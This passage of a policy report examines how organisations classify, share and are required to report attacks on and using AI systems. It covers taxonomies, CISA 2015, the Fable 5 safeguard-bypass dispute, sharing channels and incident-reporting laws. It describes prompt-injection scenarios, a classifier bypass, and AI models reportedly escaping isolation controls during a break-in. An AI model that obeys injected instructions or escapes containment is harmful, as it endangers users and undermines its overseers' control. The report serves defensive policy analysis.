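| A perfect common taxonomy | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Twice as many reports, same hub | 100 | 81% | 81 |

On these invented numbers, perfecting the taxonomy would help about as much as receiving 23% more reports (1/0.81 ≈ 1.23). The calculation may overstate the value of extra reports, which may only repeat what defenders know. It may also understate the harm of bad labels, because it treats them as useless when they could mislead someone. But if most attacks never reach a shared database, reporting has far more room to improve than labelling does.

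Common categories could still save analysts time. In 14 interviews with professionals who used paid intelligence, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers worried less about gaps in coverage than the researchers had expected. Customers valued selective, well-prepared feeds because their analysts had little time. A shared taxonomy might appeal to them for the same reason, even if it didn't help them find attacks they would otherwise have missed.

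CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, an industry coalition's review of security frameworks, identifies a lack of AI-specific threat intelligence and a lack of mappings between frameworks. It advises organisations to use several frameworks together.

### Objections to a single scheme

Developers, security analysts and regulators ask different questions. In the *Standardized Threat Taxonomy*, a scheme for estimating losses, Huwyler treats this as a reason for a common language. Huwyler describes a "Tower of Babel" in which engineers discuss ways of manipulating a model while boards and lawyers want to know about liability.

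In its table of audiences, CoSAI recommends OWASP's list for language-model applications to ten of 11 audiences, all except executives, and ATLAS to four. This suggests that people with different jobs can share some categories. But a label that serves everyone will probably be broad, and analysts who need ATLAS's detail would still have to record it somewhere. A scheme with separate facets could accommodate both broad labels and detail better than a single tree.

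Another objection is that early standards lock in mistakes. Attacks on agents barely featured in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, and a mandatory scheme based on it would have served companies badly a year later. Version numbers and regular releases let maintainers correct errors, but they don't help a company that meets a new attack between releases. Having several competing schemes also helps somewhat, because one may include an attack that the others omit.

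A standard might instead be ignored. Antivirus researchers proposed a common convention for naming viruses in the early 1990s, and others later tried the Common Malware Enumeration. Roa and colleagues report that researchers still need special tools to reconcile the names antivirus products use. A new taxonomy that doesn't replace the existing ones adds to the fragmentation. Linking every pair of eight taxonomies takes 28 crosswalks, and adding a ninth raises that to 36.

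Lists also tend to become checklists. Huwyler offers the taxonomy to auditors as a "definitive 'Audit Checklist'", and some buyers of security products already treat ATT&CK that way. Several lists wouldn't prevent this, since a vendor can advertise coverage of all of them. But if every company checks the same list, they may all neglect the same attack. Auditors could reduce that risk by asking for test results for each category and for some attacks that aren't on the list.

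Finally, the single owner of a shared taxonomy can run out of money, lose interest or favour its own products. Forrester would prefer a neutral body to run the hacking-group mapping, because vendors have a stake in their own brands. An open licence would let others continue an abandoned scheme, but they would first have to agree on who should. A hub also has an owner, but the frameworks it connects would continue if that owner stopped work.

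### Three designs

A third option is to standardise only a small core and let each organisation add its own detail.

| | Single scheme | Hub with crosswalks | Common core with local extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an organisation records | A label from the shared taxonomy | A label from its own framework | A few shared fields and its own detailed label |
| Translation between two organisations | None | Two steps | None for the shared fields, a crosswalk for the rest |
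| A new kind of attack | Waits for the next release | Can enter one framework before the hub | Can enter an extension at once |
| If the owner stops work | Everyone's categories go out of date | The crosswalks go out of date | The core goes out of date, but extensions can still change |
| Main weakness | Hard to suit every user | Loses distinctions that the hub lacks | Details are hard to compare |

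A single scheme works best for a group with similar needs, such as the security teams in one industry. A hub suits established frameworks that nobody will give up, especially if analysts mostly want to find related reports and can read the originals. For a public database of AI attacks, the core with extensions looks most promising, because the database's contributors will include companies that already use different frameworks.

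The core could have four fields: the kind of event (an attack on AI, an attack using AI or an incident caused by an AI agent), the broad method, the effect and the strength of the evidence. If two analysts agree on each field 90% of the time, as in the seven-facet example, they would fill in all four identically about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), compared with 48% for seven facets.

In the earlier example, an attacker plants a false memory in a bill-paying agent and then sends it a fake invoice. Everyone would record this as an attack on AI that caused a loss of integrity, and mark the evidence as "observed". A security team could add the ATLAS number for context poisoning, a developer could add OWASP's entry for the same weakness, and an insurer could add the sum lost. Someone counting attacks on AI could use all three reports without a crosswalk.

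The method field would be harder to fill in because the attacker both injected an instruction and poisoned the agent's memory, and analysts could choose either. The core would need a rule, such as recording how the attacker first influenced the system, which in this case was prompt injection.

Each local category should also belong to exactly one core category in each field it describes. A framework's maintainers could then match the categories once, instead of leaving every analyst to guess. If a local category was too broad to fit within one core category, the maintainers would have to split it or ask the analyst to fill in the core field by hand.

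*Atomic Security Concerns* (2026) goes further and hypothesizes that a small set of basic concerns could be combined to express the concepts in all security frameworks. It argues against relying on crosswalks alone because they depend on the concepts in the frameworks they connect. For instance, if neither framework has a category for an agent choosing its own target, no crosswalk between them can supply one. A core needs some categories of its own, though not such an ambitious theory.

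Bieringer and colleagues' reporting form is already close to this design, since it has shared fields and lets reporters choose which framework to use for the type of attack. Adding a compulsory field for the broad type of attack, with the same short list of answers for everyone, would make it possible to count the reports by type. If several organisations later added the same category to their extensions, the maintainers could move it into the core and would have real cases to test its definition.

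## Why do organisations withhold what they know about AI attacks?

A common core of attack categories is useful only if organisations report attacks using it. An organisation that reports an attack pays for the report, but most of the benefit goes to others. As a result, many worthwhile reports are never written.

### The free-rider problem

Suppose that n companies face the same attackers, and one of them discovers a new attack. Reporting it costs the author c, mostly in staff time and legal review. The author gets back s, which might be some publicity or help with its own investigation. Each of the other n − 1 companies gets b, because it can prepare for the attack. The group as a whole gains if

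s + (n − 1)b > c

but the author gains only if s > c.

With n = 50, c = 10, s = 1 and b = 2, the report costs 10 and is worth 1 + (49 × 2) = 99 to the group. But the company sharing it would bear the whole cost and gain only 1, so it withholds the report, and any of the other 49 would do the same.

A promise to share wouldn't be enough to fix this. If all 50 companies reported one attack, each would gain 1 + 98 − 10 = 89. But a company that broke its promise while the others kept theirs would gain 98, because it could read the other 49 reports without writing its own.

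Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) reached a similar conclusion in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, using a fuller model in which companies also choose how much to spend on security. Sharing lets each company reach a given level of security for less money, so everyone can gain. But without a further incentive, each company tries to benefit from the others' spending and stops sharing. Companies that share also spend less on their own security, so sharing doesn't always leave them more secure.

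The author's decision to share a report doesn't depend on b, the benefit to readers. If a common taxonomy made every report 50% more useful to readers, the value to the group would rise from 99 to 148, but the author would still not share. A standard form could reduce the author's cost, c, but in this example it would have to cut c by more than 90% before the author would share.

Raising s is more promising. If companies that contributed nothing lost access to everyone else's reports, writing one report at a cost of 10 would bring in 99. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, describes how Trinity Cyber contributes several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, and receives other members' indicators and unpublished research in return. But a contribution rule can backfire, because members may send in stale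 or trivial indicators to keep their access.

Publicity also gives some organisations a reason to share what they know. A security company can win customers by being the first to describe an attack on somebody else, but a hospital can't win them by revealing that its chatbot leaked patients' records. As a result, public records probably contain too many attacks that make their discoverers look good and too few that embarrassed the victim.

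### Other reasons to keep quiet

A written account of an attack can end up in court. The bank Capital One hired the security company Mandiant to investigate a 2019 breach that exposed data on about 100 million people in the US. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report. After an attack on an AI assistant, the company running it, the developer of its model and the maker of a connected tool could also all blame one another. A US government task force on AI discussed in November 2026 how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The discussion didn't produce a rule or any new legal protection.

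Being more open can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 publicly linked Claude to a state espionage campaign, whereas a competitor that had missed a similar campaign would have avoided that publicity. Suppose two AI companies each have 100 customers preparing attacks. One catches 80 of them and the other catches ten. If both publish their totals, the first appears to have eight times the problem.

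Evidence about attacks on language models often consists of customers' conversations. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Companies that delete prompts immediately have nothing to share later, while those that keep them have to remove names, source code and medical details before sharing them.

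Competition gives companies another reason to keep knowledge to themselves. The vendors that Bouwman and colleagues compared charged six-figure sums for their feeds, which would be hard to sell if the contents were free. Companies may also worry that talking to rivals breaks antitrust law, though this worry is probably exaggerated for purely technical information. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, asked the US Justice Department about a plan for energy companies to exchange information on cyber threats, and the department said it didn't intend to challenge the plan. AI companies would take a greater risk if they agreed on which customers to refuse or when to release their models.

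Governments withhold information too. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that knowledge of how hostile actors try to acquire and use dangerous AI capabilities will stay "locked behind highly classified walls". AI companies then have to design safeguards without knowing which attackers most worry their own government.

Attackers can copy what defenders publish. A jailbreak can be a few lines of text, ready to paste, and the developer may not be able to block it completely. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one bypass in general terms without printing the prompts. The company's draft scale for jailbreak severity rates a technique higher if it is public than if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential.

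A common taxonomy would help with some of these barriers more than others.

| Barrier | Would a common taxonomy ease it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | A little | A standard form takes less time, but readers still get most of the benefit |
| Legal liability | No | A clearly labelled report could be more useful to someone suing the company |
| Reputation | Probably not | Comparable figures could make the more open company look worse |
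| Customers' privacy | Partly | A company can share the type of attack without the conversation |
| Competition and antitrust | Partly | Agreed fields can exclude prices and release plans, but exclusive knowledge is still worth money |
| Classified information | Partly | Officials can name a type of attack without revealing how they know about it |
| Copying | Partly | A category warns defenders without giving attackers the text |

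When a taxonomy helps, it is mostly because it lets organisations disclose less about an attack. A report that reads "indirect prompt injection, loss of confidentiality, observed" protects the customer and gives attackers nothing to copy, but it is also of little use to a defender who wants to test a similar assistant.

### The US law that protects sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the legal risk in the United States. People often call it CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency CISA. It allows companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government. Its definition of an indicator is much broader than an indicator of compromise, and covers information necessary to describe or identify, among other things:

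- malicious reconnaissance
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one or defeating a security control
- a method of getting a legitimate user to help the attacker unwittingly
- the actual or potential harm from an incident.

If a company follows the Act's rules, nobody can sue it for sharing an indicator, and exchanging indicators with a competitor doesn't break antitrust law. The government can't release the information in response to freedom of information requests, and regulators generally can't use it against the company's lawful activities. Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. A company that shares with the government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses a system run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a phone call to an official may not qualify.

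The Act doesn't require anyone to share, and it doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the attack itself. In the free-rider model, it reduces c but barely changes s. If legal risk made up four of the ten units of cost in the example, removing it entirely would still leave the author with a cost of six and a return of one.

Congress wrote the definitions before companies ran language-model assistants. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant email a customer's file to an attacker probably qualifies as a method of exploiting a vulnerability, but the rest of the customer's conversation probably doesn't unless someone needs it to understand the attack.

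Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The Act defines a threat in terms of harm to an information system or the information in it, and excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms. Getting a chatbot to write something offensive probably wouldn't count. A jailbreak that produces a working attack on someone else's computer might, but a lawyer could argue that the model's safety filter isn't a "security control" because it doesn't protect the system it runs on.

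Information about a model's behaviour qualifies if it points to a security threat. A burst of strange queries that looks like an attempt to copy a model may count as reconnaissance, but a tendency to give biased answers would not. Near misses can also qualify, because the definition includes potential harm. An agent that tried to break into another company's server and failed would probably be covered, even without a human attacker. It's less clear whether an agent that almost deleted files it had permission to delete would be covered, because the Act refers to an "unauthorized effort".

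The Act has been close to expiry for more than a year. It lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it has lapsed "a handful of times" in two years, but *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts only two lapses. A stopgap law approved in September set the current expiry date of 11 December 2026.

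Business groups are asking Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the Act in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Trump administration also wants a renewal lasting several years. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The Act will lapse on 11 December unless Congress acts. On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again. Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate next year, which could make a longer renewal easier.

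If the Act lapsed, sharing would remain legal, and the Act's protections would still cover anything companies had already shared under it. However, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that industry groups and federal officials have both warned that company lawyers would advise against sharing anything new. The industry groups have an interest in keeping the protections, but researchers could test the warning by comparing how many indicators companies shared before, during and after the earlier lapses.

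### The dispute over Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, and the two sides disagreed about what the problem was.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities through prompting, despite these safeguards.

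According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Then on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, stressing that other companies' leading models were also a concern.

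The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. It then barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government's stated concerns went beyond the bypass. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A senior official also said the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials had some reason to worry about any bypass,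 because Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and Fable differed from Mythos mainly in its safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The vulnerabilities Fable had found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

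Much of the disagreement was about how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do, which the two sides could have tested together. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it "believe[d]" was the basis of the directive, so it wasn't even certain that it had the right document.

Anthropic's account also changed with further investigation. Its first statement mentioned only that Fable had identified vulnerabilities. Its account on 30 June, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including small and older ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little that was new, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had the most to lose from a different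 result.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon finding would probably get the lowest rating, because other models could do the same things. Officials who disagreed would at least know which claim to test. But the scale wouldn't have addressed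 Lutnick's concern about who might obtain the models, and some of the companies helping to design it would prefer low ratings.

Amazon's discovery of a bypass led within days to a shutdown that hurt Anthropic, a company Amazon had invested in, even though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. That may change who reports the next bypass, and to whom. Another investor might tell only the developer, while a competitor might go straight to the government.

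### What AI companies' own reports leave out

AI companies can see attackers' prompts, so their threat reports are among the best public sources on attacks using AI. But publishing them is voluntary, and a company is most likely to do it when it has something to gain. A typical report describes an operation that the company discovered and stopped, which makes its security team look effective. Reports can't include attacks that the company never detected, and they may leave out attacks it noticed too late.

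The reports also differ in how useful they are to defenders. Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 explains how the group organised its attacks and how much of the work the AI did, but doesn't name the victims or provide indicators that other companies could search for. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published the same month, gives defenders something more concrete to look for because it describes particular malware, including LameHug. But Google calls LameHug PROMPTSTEAL, so readers have to know that both names refer to the same program.

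OpenAI's *Influence and Cyber Operations* (2024) lists what attackers asked its models to do and assigns each request to a category such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance". Anthropic's study of banned accounts used ATT&CK instead, so an analyst can't simply add up the two companies' results.

Sometimes each organisation knows different facts about an attack. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that its models had bypassed isolation controls and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face separately reported that an autonomous agent, apparently the same one, had reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials. OpenAI could better explain how its models escaped, while Hugging Face could better explain what they reached.

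Even a detailed report of this kind usually lacks the information needed to estimate how common misuse is. Suppose a company bans 600 accounts in a year for preparing cyberattacks. If it also staged realistic attacks through test accounts and caught 60% of them, the number of malicious accounts would be about 1,000 (600/0.6). If it caught only 10%, the number would be about 6,000. Both estimates could be too low, because real attackers might be harder to catch than the testers. But without such a test, the 600 is only a minimum.

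After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give it threat reports before publication. That should help officials, but Anthropic still decides what counts as significant, and most other defenders have to wait for the public version. Companies could give those defenders more useful information at little risk, including the results of staged tests, the time between an account's first malicious request and its ban, and the number of banned users who came back. None of this would reveal a customer's conversation or a prompt that attackers could copy.

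## Who collects AI threat information, and who controls the categories?

A company in the United States can report an attack on its AI system to a non-profit, an industry group or one of several government agencies. If the attack does enough damage, a law may specify whom it must tell. Some recipients ask how the attacker got in, and others mainly ask who was hurt. The newest federal channel doesn't take reports of attacks.

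### Four voluntary channels

| Channel | Status | What goes in | Who sees it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Opened in September 2024 | Incidents involving AI systems in real use | Trusted contributors | Anonymised incident data |
| Frontier Model Forum | Agreement announced in March 2025 | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models | Member companies | Warnings to other members |
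| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Proposed in August 2026 | Incidents and near misses | Not settled, but affected organisations would hear quickly | Possibly tests, detection rules and guidance |
| Gold Eagle | Launched in July 2026 | Software flaws, mainly ones that AI has found | Government, software makers and later the public | Ranked flaws and suggested fixes |

MITRE's channel is the closest to ordinary threat intelligence. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where trusted contributors report AI incidents and receive anonymised data about others' incidents. The record is based on STIX, so existing security tools should be able to read it. The paper also stresses the value of details about the AI components, the attacker and how the victim detected the attack, which public databases often lack.

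MITRE already runs a similar exchange for aviation safety data. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report, but it also prevents researchers outside the group from counting the incidents or checking how anyone classified them. Colter and colleagues wrote when the site had just opened, so their account shows how the exchange is supposed to work, but not how much companies use it.

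The Frontier Model Forum has far fewer members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Under a 2025 agreement, a member that finds a jailbreak can warn the others without publishing the prompt. But the banks and hospitals that build assistants on these companies' models aren't members.

Forum membership also doesn't determine who else learns about a problem. Amazon and Anthropic were both members in June 2026, when the White House learned within days that Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

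SAFE is the only one of the four designed around failures by AI agents, including near misses. A group of more than 120 organisations brought together by NVIDIA published the plan on 4 August 2026. According to Muncaster, the draft calls for reviews that cover the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people involved, and for governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules that anyone can reuse. That would help small companies with no security researchers, but it would give them little reason to submit reports of their own. SAFE was still a proposal that could not yet accept reports, and its backers were asking outsiders to help write the guidelines.

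### What Gold Eagle does and doesn't collect

Gold Eagle came out of an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. By the time of the launch, the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, according to the White House (2026).

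The Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects flaws in software of any kind, especially those that AI tools have found. It does not collect reports of attacks, though the title of CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* could suggest that it does. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that companies should keep reporting active incidents elsewhere. If hidden instructions caused a company's AI assistant to leak a customer's file, Gold Eagle might take a report of the weakness in the assistant, but the company would have to report the theft to another body.

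Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can submit one, even anonymously, and VINCE later publishes the flaw and a suggested fix, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Existing sharing centres can pass the results on. WaterISAC is taking part and will forward anything relevant to water companies, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

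Security experts doubt that finding flaws is the main problem. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who points out that federal agencies already miss deadlines for fixing flaws on CISA's list of more than 1,600 that attackers are known to have used. Sending agencies more findings doesn't give them more engineers to fix the flaws. But *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the programme could still help organisations decide what to fix first.

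Companies may also hesitate to take part. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that it was unclear what legal protection a company would get for reporting, which matters most when a flaw has no fix yet. The programme may not stay entirely voluntary for banks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests regulators could start to mention it in their expectations of how banks manage vulnerabilities.

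### The AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government also called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, including attacks. It gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, working with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

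In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that the plan for an AI information-sharing centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government doesn't appear to have opened the centre since. A private organisation already uses the same name, AI-ISAC, and announced its launch at the Kennedy Space Center in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). A company that searches for "AI-ISAC" could easily send its report to the private organisation instead of the government's planned centre.

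IT-ISAC, the IT industry's information-sharing centre, argues that a new centre for AI threats is unnecessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and notes that there is no ISAC for phishing. Existing centres already discuss AI threats with their members, and the government could send them its intelligence today.

Sharing threat information by industry makes sense for attacks that use AI. A hospital that receives a phishing email needs much the same help whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and the health sector's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) knows which systems hospitals run. Sharing by industry makes less sense for attacks on AI, because one hostile prompt may work against assistants in ten industries that share a model. Each industry's centre might see a single odd incident, while a centre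 organised around the technology would see all ten.

Existing ISACs could get the same view by pooling their reports, and IT-ISAC notes that they already share intelligence through a national council. But they would need to label the incidents the same way to notice the connection, and a shared core of categories would help them do that.

### A task force without CISA

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period would end in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, including cybersecurity.

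One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response, according to EconoTimes. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force had not adopted any standards by then. If it does, it will have to define a "safety incident", and that definition could matter more than anything in MITRE's or NIST's catalogues.

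CISA has been absent from the public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warn the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. CISA officials may be advising the task force in private. They have evidence it needs, because CISA responded to the incidents behind its November alert about attackers' AI agents.

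In January 2025, CISA published a playbook with a voluntary process for companies to share information about AI security, which it hoped would also include international partners (CISA, 2025). Since then it has lost roughly 1,000 staff, according to MeriTalk. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told Axios that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats were changing but lacked "the bench strength" to do so (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that the administration's cyber leadership was changing again in November.

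Other agencies have taken on parts of the work. Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury. Some commentators question that choice because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the department's main areas of expertise. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* also notes that Gold Eagle may overlap with the financial sector's ISAC. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. NIST, which writes the government's taxonomy of attacks, is part of the Commerce Department.

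At launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A company with one incident to report may therefore not know which of these agencies will share its information with the others.

A new forum for industry and government hasn't removed the legal worries either. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, which replaces a council the administration had scrapped the year before. The old council gave participants liability protection when they discussed incidents as a group. The new charter omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, so companies would have to rely on other laws, such as the 2015 information-sharing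 act.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to put CISA back in charge by making AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give AI companies access to government services such as incident response and tailored threat intelligence. The non-profit favours CISA because it already manages eight sectors and coordinates across agencies. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts that trying to name any lead agency would start a turf war.

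### An AI threat fusion centre

Hersman proposes a different kind of body, an AI threat fusion centre, where analysts from several organisations would combine what they know. The government could contribute intelligence about who is trying to misuse advanced models, and AI companies could contribute what they observe about their users' behaviour and their models' abilities.

Hersman's case rests mainly on threats beyond cybersecurity. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies have at least some experience sharing information about them. Attempts to make biological weapons with AI would be rare, and what is known about them would often be secret. Suppose a developer notices an account asking unusual questions about a virus. On their own, the questions may look like a student's. An intelligence agency might know that the account belongs to someone it has watched for years, but today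 the developer and the agency have no routine way to combine what they know.

Hersman cites two think tanks with similar ideas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national security intelligence with developers.

Another centre could make it even harder to know where to report, because the AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle already have overlapping tasks. A centre that handles secrets also has to restrict who takes part. The largest developers could probably get security clearances for enough staff, but a small company or a university with an open model might not, and a hospital running an AI assistant would be unlikely to see the results.

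A government-run centre would find it harder to win AI companies' trust than to arrange clearances. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 after officials heard about a bypass. A company might fear that a candid report to the centre would have the same result, unless the law kept the centre's information away from officials who can restrict models. But officials could hardly ignore a report of a serious danger, so any such barrier would need exceptions, which would still worry companies.

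The record of earlier fusion centres is also mixed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US states set up dozens of them to share intelligence on terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee found that the reports they sent to the federal government were often late, poor or unrelated to terrorism. An AI centre would have fewer members and a narrower subject, which might help. It would still need a measure of success other than the number of reports it produces, such as how often its information led a developer to impose a ban or add a safeguard.

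### Compulsory reports and their categories

Some laws make reporting mandatory. They use their own definitions because lawmakers wrote these laws to find out about serious harm, not to help analysts compare attacks.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
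| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | The infrastructure operator, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |

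These duties begin at different times. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The duty for high-risk systems was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone its high-risk rules. The Commission's proposal would delay them until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

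Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but operators don't have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen hoped in February 2026 to make an announcement about the rule within weeks.

To see how the definitions differ, suppose that all these duties are in force. A power company uses the same AI agent to help control its networks in Spain and Texas. An attacker hides instructions in a maintenance report. The agent reads them and cuts power to 40,000 homes in each place for six hours, but nobody is hurt.

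In Texas, the power company would probably have to tell CISA within 72 hours. In Spain, the duty would fall on the company that supplied the agent, but it might not apply, because the EU's definition covers disruption that is serious and irreversible, and power returned the same day. In California, the developer of the underlying model would probably report nothing, because no one was killed or injured and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

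Now suppose one person in Spain dies because a home ventilator loses power. The agent's supplier would have to report, since the EU's definition includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly. It becomes unclear whether California would require a report, because SB 53 covers a "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death, and lawyers could disagree about whether a model that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions is out of control. The death changes who has to report the attack, even though the attacker's method is the same in both versions.

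An analyst who later wanted to count prompt injections might miss this one. CIRCIA does call for the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures where they are known. SB 53 calls for the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a short plain description, so a developer could comply without using the words "prompt injection". The EU's definition is also organised by harm, so the method might appear only in the free text.

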